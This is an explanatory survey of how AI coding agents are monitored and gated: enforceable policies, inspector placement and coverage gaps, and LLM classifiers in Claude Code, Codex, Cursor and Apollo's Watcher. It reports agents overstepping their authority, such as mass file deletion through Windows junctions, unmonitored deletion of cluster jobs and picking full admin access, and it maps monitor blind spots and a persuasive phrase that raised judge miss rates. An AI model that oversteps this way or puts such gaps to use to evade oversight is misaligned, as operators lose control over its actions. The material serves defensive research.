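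With suitable policies, this design could stop request C. The key would carry a label from the configuration file, and some readers of a public notice board would not be permitted by that label. Encoding the key first would make no difference, because the encoded text inherits the label. The design could also stop request B if the customer numbers came from a planted email. But if the program searched the database with the wrong filter, the numbers would come from a trusted lookup and B would pass.

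Such tracking is difficult to add to an ordinary agent, because one model reads everything and writes new text, and the harness cannot trace which words derive from the key. A strict tracker would have to treat everything the model writes after reading the key as possibly secret, so it would block a lot of harmless work. CaMeL avoids this by planning before it reads, which suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request.

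### What a gate can guarantee

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a check can guarantee at all. The check in question is a gate, which decides on each action before it takes effect and cannot undo it afterwards. Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and money under three policies:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never send one recipient more than a fixed amount in a day.
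- It must send nothing after the user withdraws its access.

To enforce a policy in Ray's sense, the gate must stop every violation and never block or alter an action in a sequence that complies. Ray proves that a gate can do this exactly when two conditions hold. First, every violation must be complete at a specific action, so that nothing later could correct it. Second, the gate must be able to determine, from its record of past actions and the facts available to it, whether the next action would complete a violation. The gate then enforces the policy by refusing any action that would.

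The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. If the gate allows a proposed payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to comply.

The payment limit and the withdrawal of access meet both conditions. To enforce them, the gate needs a running total for each recipient, a clock it can trust and a record of whether the user has withdrawn access. The policy on personal data would also meet both conditions if the gate could always determine correctly whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes it can, but in practice no fixed rule can do this. A pattern can find a phone number but can't determine whether it belongs to a person or a company's front desk. The sentence "the baker on Mill Street is back in hospital" reveals someone's health but matches no pattern. A person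 or a model has to judge what the text means, and will sometimes be wrong.

The guarantee then becomes a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Ray shows that no combination of rules around a judge can beat the best trade-off the judge's information allows. In one test on short instructions from AgentDojo, thresholds were set to miss at most 10% of the harmful instructions. Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of them but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. The set had only 35 harmful instructions, which forces a cautious threshold, so a larger set might well give a lower false-alarm rate.

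The contacts raise the same issue. A gate can guarantee "Delete only test contacts" if the database marks test contacts and the gate can look up the mark. Without a mark, someone has to judge whether a contact called Jan Test is a real person.

When a fixed rule covers a case, it has a large advantage over a judge, because an attacker cannot change its result with persuasive wording. Ray added a short phrase about an administrator's prior approval to the text that 11 language-model judges were assessing. For eight of them, the share of harmful items missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The phrase would not affect the payment limit, which depends only on the recipient, the amount and the day. Like an allowlist, such a rule always gives the same result for the same data. An attacker can still feed it false data, as with the planted directory entry, or look for a case that no rule covers.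 For an action as drastic as deleting a production database, a rule that always requires a person's approval seems well worth the occasional delay.

### Security rules that people write

Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often write instructions for it in a file called CLAUDE.md. The model reads these instructions but may not follow them. Claude Code also has built-in controls, mainly permission rules that allow or block commands, file paths and web domains by pattern. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files these controls could enforce.

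Yan collected 481 public files and extracted 4,661 lines and sentences with words such as "must" and "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 144, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180. When a control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions and who must give approval, the estimated share of rules with a matching control fell to 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). A looser standard, applied by one person, gave 14.3%. The strict figure is the better guide to what the controls can enforce. The model found every match that the practitioners accepted, but they accepted only about 35% of the matches it reported, because it tended to count controls that covered only part of a rule.

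Yan describes four kinds of rule that the patterns could not express:

- **Rules with a condition.** A developer may want the agent to publish a software package only when making a release. A pattern can block the publishing command or ask about it every time, but it cannot tell whether this is a release.
- **Rules about content.** "Never commit secrets" depends on what is in the files, and the permission patterns cover only commands and locations.
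- **Rules about meaning or the state of a system.** One file let the server program read a certain financial value but never change it. A rule about file paths cannot express this.
- **Rules about where data flows.** One developer wanted only calls to language models to leave the network. A list of permitted domains does not say what each connection carries.

Yan's 4.4% counts only controls that need no extra code, which leaves out secret scanners and custom scripts, so it is not a limit on fixed rules in general. A scanner would help with many rules about content. Rules that depend on the purpose of an action are harder, because pattern matching on a command can't show why the agent is running it. The extraction also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and those may differ from the ones it found.

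### A path that led somewhere else

A rule that covers a case can also give the wrong answer when the text it compares does not match what is on the disk. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows. Antipov (2026) describes the incident in detail in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

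The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and erased what it found there. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the old copy. It also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause.

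Suppose a rule had allowed the agent to delete files only inside `C:\work\mirror`. The path `C:\work\mirror\data\prices.csv` would satisfy that rule even if `data` were a junction to `C:\work\live\data`, which would make the file part of the live project. A safer check would find the path's real location before comparing it with the allowed folder, much as OpenShell's proxy looks up the numerical address behind a host name. The check has to run at each deletion, since the command that starts the script might not mention any of these paths. A sandbox that restricts file access can enforce such a limit while the script runs, but according to Antipov, Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows.

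## Where an inspector sits and which actions it never sees

An inspector can judge only the actions that reach it. A harmful action that takes another route is a false negative however good the inspector's judgment is, and the inspector's log will not show that it was missed. For example, a check that read only the command starting Claude Code's mirror script could have missed every deletion that followed.

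Inspectors commonly sit in a gateway between the agent and its tool servers, in a hook inside the harness, or in the operating system kernel.

### Gateway, harness and kernel

A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A gateway in front of these servers receives each call first. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a policy engine. The arguments matter because a call that sets the number of copies of a program to run is routine for most values but shuts the program down at zero.

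A gateway in front of tool servers could read the bodies of requests A, B and C if the agent reached the customer database through one of those servers, but it receives nothing when a script opens its own connection. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion with a command, so such a gateway would probably have missed it.

A hook is code that a developer can add to the harness to run before each tool call. It receives the tool's name and arguments, and can also use the conversation. A hook could have read the whole PocketOS command. But it can't observe what a tool does once it is running. If the call starts a script, the hook would have to infer from the script's text what it will do.

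The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A check in the kernel can therefore cover scripts and everything they start.

The kernel's records contain much less meaning, though. They give file paths, network addresses and the history of each process, but not the tool call or conversation behind an event. They also include events from unrelated programs. Programs normally encrypt web traffic before handing it to the kernel, so requests A, B and C would all appear as the same program connecting to the same address. For a check that used only these records, the FNR and FPR on A and B would again sum to 1.

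### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) worked out in *guardscope* how much a control covers from each position. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can turn into an effect, and eight positions for the control, one of which is no control at all. They call an action "checked" if its path crosses the point where the control makes decisions, though the control may still give the wrong verdict. An action is "bypassed" if its path misses that point and nothing else blocks it, and "prevented" if something outside the control's policy blocks it, such as a network filter that refuses direct connections.

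The table counts the paths with each outcome in their analysis.

| Placement | What the control can read | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | Contents and headers of calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Same gateway, direct network connections blocked | Contents and headers of calls | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
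| Same again, local tool servers also routed through it | Contents and headers of calls | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission checks | Tool name, arguments, session | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness's permission checks plus a gateway | All of the above | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | Argument values | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | File paths, addresses, process history | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

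An inspector placed anywhere outside the kernel misses five kinds of activity: operations that the harness performs directly, work passed to another program on the same machine, jobs given to a scheduler, processes that outlive the tool call, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. No combination of gateways and harness checks covers them. Adding a gateway to a harness check only gives the inspector more information about the calls it already receives.

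One of the five paths, operations that the harness performs directly, is open to dispute. Toyoda and colleagues' example is Claude Code's built-in file editing, but Claude Code's permission rules cover file paths, as Yan describes, so at least some of those edits presumably do reach a check. The list of five may also be incomplete, since the researchers built it from existing harnesses, in discussion with two AI models, and do not prove that nothing is missing.

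To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran real controls on a fixed set of 15 actions:

1. They started the control and attempted one action that its policy had to refuse, to make sure it was working.
2. They replayed the 15 actions through a harness, with no language model involved, so that every run was the same.
3. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel.
4. They compared the control's decision log with the kernel records. An action that took effect without a decision counted as bypassed, and a refusal counted only if the kernel records confirmed that the action had not happened.

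Harness checks and a gateway together evaluated all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or accessed credentials, took effect without any policy decision.

The researchers' kernel control, ActPlane, checked seven of the 15 actions. A kernel control could in principle check far more, but it covers only the events its developers have written hooks for. ActPlane missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message. Judging by the separate runs, ActPlane and the harness checks together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

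The 15 actions tested only four of the 15 paths, including only one of the five that no inspector outside the kernel sees. The results for the other 11 paths come from the analysis alone.

Claims of full coverage need to be tested. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway built into a kernel, claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths. Its author withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43.

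### Coverage against content

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an inspector in the kernel improves detection of broken rules. The study used 38 rules from real software projects, such as running the tests before saving a change. For each rule, a coding agent produced three records of breaking it: one through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless to run. ActPlane's kernel inspector detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three controls that worked on tool calls detected 34–40% overall, and almost none of the violations through harmless-looking files.

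A control that caught every direct violation and nothing else would have scored 33%, because the researchers chose to make two thirds of the violations indirect. The gap depends heavily on that choice and would be smaller for an agent that mostly breaks rules directly. ActPlane also raised fewer false alarms, wrongly interfering with 18 of 76 harmless records, against 24 to 28 for the other three.

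The kernel's lack of access to content is a more serious limit. The same researchers sorted 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 projects. About 45% concerned events that ActPlane could check, such as running a command or writing to a folder. Another 38% depended on file contents, which ActPlane does not inspect. The remaining 17% concerned things like the agent's reasoning or style.

Some designs try to join the two views. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that reads the agent's decrypted exchanges with its model and records kernel events at the same time. It links the two by process ancestry, timing, and matching file names and addresses. A second language model then reviews the combined record. In one test, a hidden instruction made an agent that was building a program send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. The system condensed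 521 events to 37, and the reviewing model recognised the attack. This is a single case with no error rate, and the review runs separately from the agent's work, so it may come too late to stop an attack.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a design that can block system calls by holding each one before the kernel executes it. A fixed profile handles the calls it covers, and a language model judges the rest. The model is also given the task and the tool call, so it can consider both the system call's effect and its apparent purpose. Network requests go through a separate proxy, much like the one in OpenShell.

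### How unseen actions add to the miss rate

Let u be the share of harmful actions that take effect without reaching the inspector, and m the share that it misses among those that do reach it. Then:

total FNR = u + (1 − u) × m

Suppose 30% of harmful actions never reach the inspector (u = 0.3), and it misses 10% of those that do (m = 0.1). Out of 100 harmful actions, 30 never reach the inspector and it misses 7 of the other 70, so the total share missed is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. A developer who tested the inspector only on actions it was given would report a false negative rate (FNR) of 10%.

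A perfect judge in the same position would still have a total FNR of 30%. Halving m reduces the total only from 37% to 33.5%, while halving u reduces it to 23.5%.

The inspector with the widest coverage does not always have the lowest total FNR. Suppose a kernel inspector leaves only 5% of harmful actions unseen but, for lack of content, misses 60% of those it sees. Its total FNR is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62, or 62%, much worse than the first inspector's 37%. It may be more useful as a second inspector. If it caught 40% of the 30 actions that never reached the first one, the total FNR would fall from 37% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that adding a weak inspector in a new position can reduce misses more than slightly improving a good one.

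In practice u is hard to measure. Five of the 15 paths escape the inspector, but that doesn't make u one third, because u is a share of harmful actions, not of paths. Most agents may rarely use those five paths, or an agent may turn to them when it is blocked. An inspector can also skip actions that do reach its position. Claude Code's auto mode sends only some tiers of action to its classifier, and the benchmark AmPermBench found harmful file edits that no classifier had judged.

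The published coverage figures are mostly shares of traffic. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports the evaluation group METR's estimate that 75–94% of one class of OpenAI's internal agent traffic, and 99.2% of internal Codex traffic, was eligible for monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) points out that these figures describe the system on and before 21 July 2026, while OpenAI was still expanding it. If harmful actions were spread evenly over the first class of traffic, u would be between 0.06 and 0.25.

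Sampling has the same effect as a blind spot. According to a security blog's post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's internal monitors reviewed 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding harnesses, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. For a single harmful action in the second group, u is 0.998, so the quality of the judge hardly affects the chance of catching it. A longer series of harmful actions is more likely to be sampled at least once.

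The same post describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on an Anthropic computing cluster. The agent was not monitored, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

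An operator can reduce u by inspecting more paths or by closing them. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) states that complete coverage of an action requires every available path to an equivalent effect to either go through the authorisation check or be denied. Closing paths is often easier than inspecting them. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a set-up where the kernel refuses every network connection from the agent's tools except the one to the gate, so coverage of network traffic no longer depends on each developer remembering to call the gate. This does not prevent changes to local files, which need no network.

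### Judging exactly the action that runs

An approval covers only the action that the inspector examined. If a different action then runs, it is uninspected and belongs in u, even though the log contains an approval. This can happen without an attacker, for example when an agent resubmits a call with one argument changed or a colleague edits a file between the approval and the run.

Security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it as a case where an agent reads or validates something in one step and acts on it in the next, after something else has changed it. The gap is hard to close from the agent's side. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the combined defences in *Mind the Gap* reduced the rate of such flaws only from 12% to 8%.

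A more direct remedy is to tie the approval to the exact call. In the protocol from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), the gateway converts the call into a standard description, then stores and fingerprints it. The user approves the call on a page that the gateway sends straight to the user's phone, so the agent cannot alter what the user reads. The gateway then executes the stored description. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the fingerprints differ and nothing runs. *Agenra* (2026) adds that each approval works for only one call, even if that call fails. Under these rules, an agent with approval to delete contacts 9001 to 9003 could not use it to delete contact 1041 or to run a second deletion.

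An approval that matches the call exactly is not enough if the call points to something that can change. A user may approve a deployment script that loads five other files. If one of those files later changes, the script can behave differently even though its own fingerprint is the same. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) therefore requires the approval to cover every file the run is configured to read. Fingerprinting the whole project would satisfy this, but a change to any unrelated file would then cancel the approval, and users would have to approve the same work repeatedly.

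Database records can change in the same way. If an employee turned test contact 9002 into a real customer after the user had approved the deletion, the approved request would still match its fingerprint. The database itself would have to check that the contact was still marked as a test at the moment of deletion.

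## How a language model judges an action before it runs

Fixed rules are bad at judging meaning, so developers increasingly use a second language model for this. It reads the proposed action and decides whether the harness may run it.

### AgentMonitor

Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, described an early version called AgentMonitor. It watched AutoGPT, an open-source agent, during automated tests on the live internet. Each output from the agent went through these steps:

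1. A simple program ignored any output that did not request an internet or file action.
2. For the rest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo read the proposed action together with the task, the agent's previous response and the contents of any Python file the agent wanted to run.
3. The model gave the action a score from 0 to 100 for how safe it was and how well it fitted the task. An action that touched a file or address outside an allowlist scored 0 automatically.
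4. The harness stopped the test if the score was too low. A threshold of 68 worked best on the training data.

The researchers read 100 of AutoGPT's 1,965 recorded outputs and found one that was off-task and none that was unsafe. This gave them too few bad outputs to test with, so they wrote 57 by hand, 30 unsafe and 27 off-task, and used them to replace 30% of the recorded outputs. Each handwritten output must have appeared about ten times, so most were probably in both the training and the test data.

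AgentMonitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs in the test data. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that were bad, was 82.1%. Since 30% of the test outputs were bad, it must have wrongly flagged about 9% of the acceptable ones (its false positive rate), which would constantly interrupt ordinary use.

Naihin and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt one at a time. Precision fell most, to 77.4%, when they removed the agent's previous response. Removing four worked examples raised precision to 90.9% but lowered recall to 93.4%. Developers of later monitors have also had to choose how much context to show the model and how many misses to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

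### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier makes the decision instead. Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Scripted runs with no user present still start in manual mode.

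At launch, auto mode sorted actions into three tiers:

- **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** File reads, searches and other tools that can't change anything run at once. So do commands that match a permission rule the user has written.
- **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
- **Everything else.** The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, new subagents (further agents to which the first one hands part of its work) and file operations outside the project.

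The user's rules could easily have left almost nothing in the third tier. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that permitted shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many of these rules permitted any Python script. Auto mode therefore suspends the broadest rules while it is on. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force, and Anthropic warns that they can let a destructive argument through without review. A setting called `classifyAllShell` sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, including those that narrow rules permit, but adds a delay each time.

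If the agent sent requests A, B and C to the customer database with `curl`, they would all reach the classifier as shell commands.

### What the classifier reads

The harness gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages to the user so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes all tool results because injected instructions arrive in them. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

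Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

In the customer database example, the classifier receives the user's request, perhaps the agent's search command, and then a deletion with three numbers in it. It doesn't receive the search results, which connect those numbers to test contacts, so it can't tell A from B unless the user gave the numbers. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation with a similar example: if the user never mentioned job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up.

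Anthropic's policy is to block the action in such a case. In one of its examples, adapted from a log of internal incidents, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent chose to delete the job with the closest name. Auto mode would stop that deletion because the job might have belonged to someone else. It would probably stop A and B for the same reason, and the user could then allow A by naming the three contacts.

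Anthropic has since given the classifier slightly more information. According to Anthropic's documentation, it now also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a report of changes not yet stored in version control. It also considers whether a code repository is public or private. Anthropic made some of these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%, mostly because it had more facts about the environment.

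A subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, but they appear where a user's message would, so any task looks authorised from within the subagent's conversation. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while the user's actual request is still visible, and reviews each of the subagent's actions as usual. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and can attach a warning to its report.

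### Block rules, exceptions and the user's wishes

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. It should evaluate the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and treat joined commands as one action. If a command deletes whatever a variable points to and the classifier can't determine what that is, current rules block the command until the agent writes out the path. This is a sensible way to handle disguised commands like those Yang's software tries to decipher, because the agent has to do the deciphering itself.

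The rules are ordinary sentences. Anthropic shipped more than twenty block rules at launch, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs, searching credential stores for usable tokens, and changing jobs that the agent did not create. The list has since grown considerably. Anthropic now ranks the classifier's rules and the user's wishes in this order:

1. Hard-deny rules block whatever the user says. By default this group contains the rule against sending data out.
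2. Soft-deny rules block destructive actions, unless an exception or the user's instructions clear them.
3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft-deny rules, for example for installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.
4. A user's explicit instruction clears a remaining soft block, but only if it describes the exact action.

A user who asks the agent to "force-push this branch" has authorised it to overwrite the history of a shared copy of the code, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise this. If the user allows an action only on some condition, the agent's own view that it has met the condition does not authorise the action either.

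Request C would fall into the first group, so a user who really wanted to post the key on the board would have to leave auto mode or send the request themselves. The PocketOS agent ran in a different product, but current rules cover both its search for a token and its deletion of a volume that nobody had specified.

Rules of this kind can also catch an action that looks ordinary but doesn't match the user's request. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Granting either level of access could be routine in another session.

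Some defaults have become stricter, but at least one has been relaxed. At launch, auto mode blocked pushing changes straight to a project's main branch. It now permits this in the repository where the user is working, though it still checks the contents of the push. Error rates measured under the old rules may therefore no longer apply.

### A fast filter and a slower second look

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model reads a prompt that ends with an instruction to err on the side of blocking, and answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. If it blocks the action, the same model reads the prompt again with a different final line, which asks for careful reasoning, and this second answer decides whether the action runs. Because only the final line changes, the second stage can reuse most of the computation from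 the first.

Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. One set contained 52 overeager actions from real sessions, in which the agent was trying to help with the task but went beyond what the user had authorised. Another contained synthetic leaks, which included secrets in POST bodies and web addresses, many of them disguised.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
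| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | FPR | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | FNR | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | FNR | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reads only what the first has flagged, so it can turn a block into an approval but never the reverse. Let m₁ be the share of harmful actions that the first stage misses, and m₂ the share of the harmful actions it catches that the second stage then releases. Let f₁ be the share of harmless actions that the first stage flags, and f₂ the share of those that the second stage still blocks. Then:

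total FNR = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

total FPR = f₁ × f₂

For the overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to be helpful, m₂ is (0.17 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066), or about 0.11. The second stage therefore released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. For the synthetic leaks the figure is about 4%. But the second stage's reasoning also corrected 95% of the false alarms, releasing 810 of the 850 calls that the first stage flagged out of every 10,000 harmless ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as consent.

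Judging roughly from the table, reasoning about every action instead of filtering first would raise recall by at most 6.6 percentage points. The first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, and the second stage released another 10.4% that the first had flagged. Without the filter, the second stage would have missed between 10.4% and 17%, depending on how many of the 6.6% it caught. The filter makes reasoning unnecessary on more than nine calls in ten.

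The first stage alone would catch more harmful actions, but few people would tolerate its false blocks. It would wrongly block about 17 calls in a session of 200 harmless ones, while the two stages together wrongly block fewer than one on average.

All three rows describe a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, and users can choose another model since version 2.1.302. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, and 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.

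### After a denial

When the monitor blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the denial in place of a tool result. The denial includes a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the reason is now only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After a false alarm, the agent usually needs one extra attempt.

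After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions. With the first stage alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of twenty after about 235 calls. In a scripted run with no user to ask, the harness originally shut the agent down at either limit. According to the current documentation, the harness still blocks the action but lets the agent continue, so long jobs can keep running but a persistent agent gets more attempts.

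If the classifier gives no usable answer, for example because its response is garbled, the harness refuses the action, so this kind of failure does not let an unchecked action through.

### Auto mode against human approval

A miss rate of 17% is high for a control that replaces a careful person. Anthropic says so too, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But most users were not reviewing carefully. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

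The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer protecting their own database. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to catch than overeager ones. Still, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests, and real users get many more requests than that. In Anthropic's records of real use, the overall approval rate was 97%.

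A second comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

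OpenAI released a comparable feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026, but it relies much more on the sandbox. Codex can run commands and edit files freely inside the sandbox. A second Codex agent decides whether to approve an action, in place of the user, only when Codex needs to cross the sandbox's boundary, for example to open a network connection that the sandbox blocks, edit a file outside the permitted folders, or make a tool call that needs approval.

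*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

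The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. For the customer database, this reviewer could compare the numbers in the deletion with the search results, and so could pass A and deny B. But if the operator had already permitted traffic to the database from inside the sandbox, all three requests would presumably run without review.

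A denial comes with a written explanation and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer mainly on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Recall was 90.3% on overeager actions and 99.3% on actions that followed a prompt injection. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark, recall was 96.1%, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any one of its actions.

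According to a footnote, the 99.3% recall on injections covers only three categories of attack: running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. Across all categories, including destructive deletion and data tampering, recall was 90.2%. The miss rate was therefore 9.8% rather than 0.7%, or fourteen times as high. Recall on the omitted categories must be lower than 90.2%. It would be about 81% if they made up half of the cases, and about 63% if they made up a quarter.

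Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed, so some of the 9.8% are arguably correct approvals with the wrong label. But deletion is the harm in request B and in the PocketOS incident, so the lower figure is more relevant to a company worried about its database.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that users themselves had approved. This figure can't be compared directly with auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, because OpenAI measured requests to leave the sandbox, which are a small and relatively risky part of what an agent does, while Anthropic measured tool calls in general.

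These results come from GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Daniel Vaughan's *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that in mid-April OpenAI replaced that model's name in the program's code with a dedicated one, codex-auto-review, which should let OpenAI change the model without changing the program. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, so the April rates may no longer apply. Command-line users still had to opt in to the feature at that time. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a new option, `--approve-for-me`, that turns it on.

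### Cursor's Auto-review and Apollo's Watcher

Cursor, the coding tool in which the PocketOS agent ran, now has a reviewer too, also called Auto-review, which is the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a small model that can open and search the project's files before it decides. This matters because the command `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does.

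To test the model, Gomes and McPeak took about twelve hours of work by Cursor's own developers, reduced it to 6,122 labelled actions, and added synthetic dangerous ones. They also ran the same case several times. If the results were split, such as six allowed and four blocked, they took this as a sign that the policy was unclear and rewrote it. By Cursor's own figures, the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the model misses dangerous actions, so these figures measure its convenience but not its safety.

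Apollo Research sells Watcher Live, a monitor that works with Claude Code and Codex. *Announcing Watcher Live* describes three steps. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions. A cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which makes the final decision. Both models rate severity from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), and by default an action needs a score of 6 to be escalated or blocked. Customers can change these thresholds, so a bank can be stricter than someone building a personal website.

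Apollo reports that Watcher catches 92.9% of actions with a true severity of 8 to 10 and blocks none with a severity of 1 to 3. These figures leave out severities 4 to 7, where judgment is hardest. That range includes Apollo's example for severity 7, a force-push over a project's main branch, which the default setting should stop. Apollo also chose the models, prompts and thresholds on the same kind of test data that produced the result, so the catch rate on new cases may well be lower.

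### Model, context, speed and cost

The four systems differ in most of their main choices. The miss rates below come from different test sets and don't rank the products.

| | Auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review | Watcher Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions the model reviews** | Those that no rule settles, apart from reads and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox | Those that allowlists and the sandbox don't cover | About 45% |
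| **Model** | Sonnet 4.6 at launch, now Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch | A small model | GPT-5.6 Luna, then Opus 4.7 |
| **Context besides user messages and tool calls** | CLAUDE.md, state of version control | Agent's visible messages, tool results | Project files, on demand | Agent's messages |
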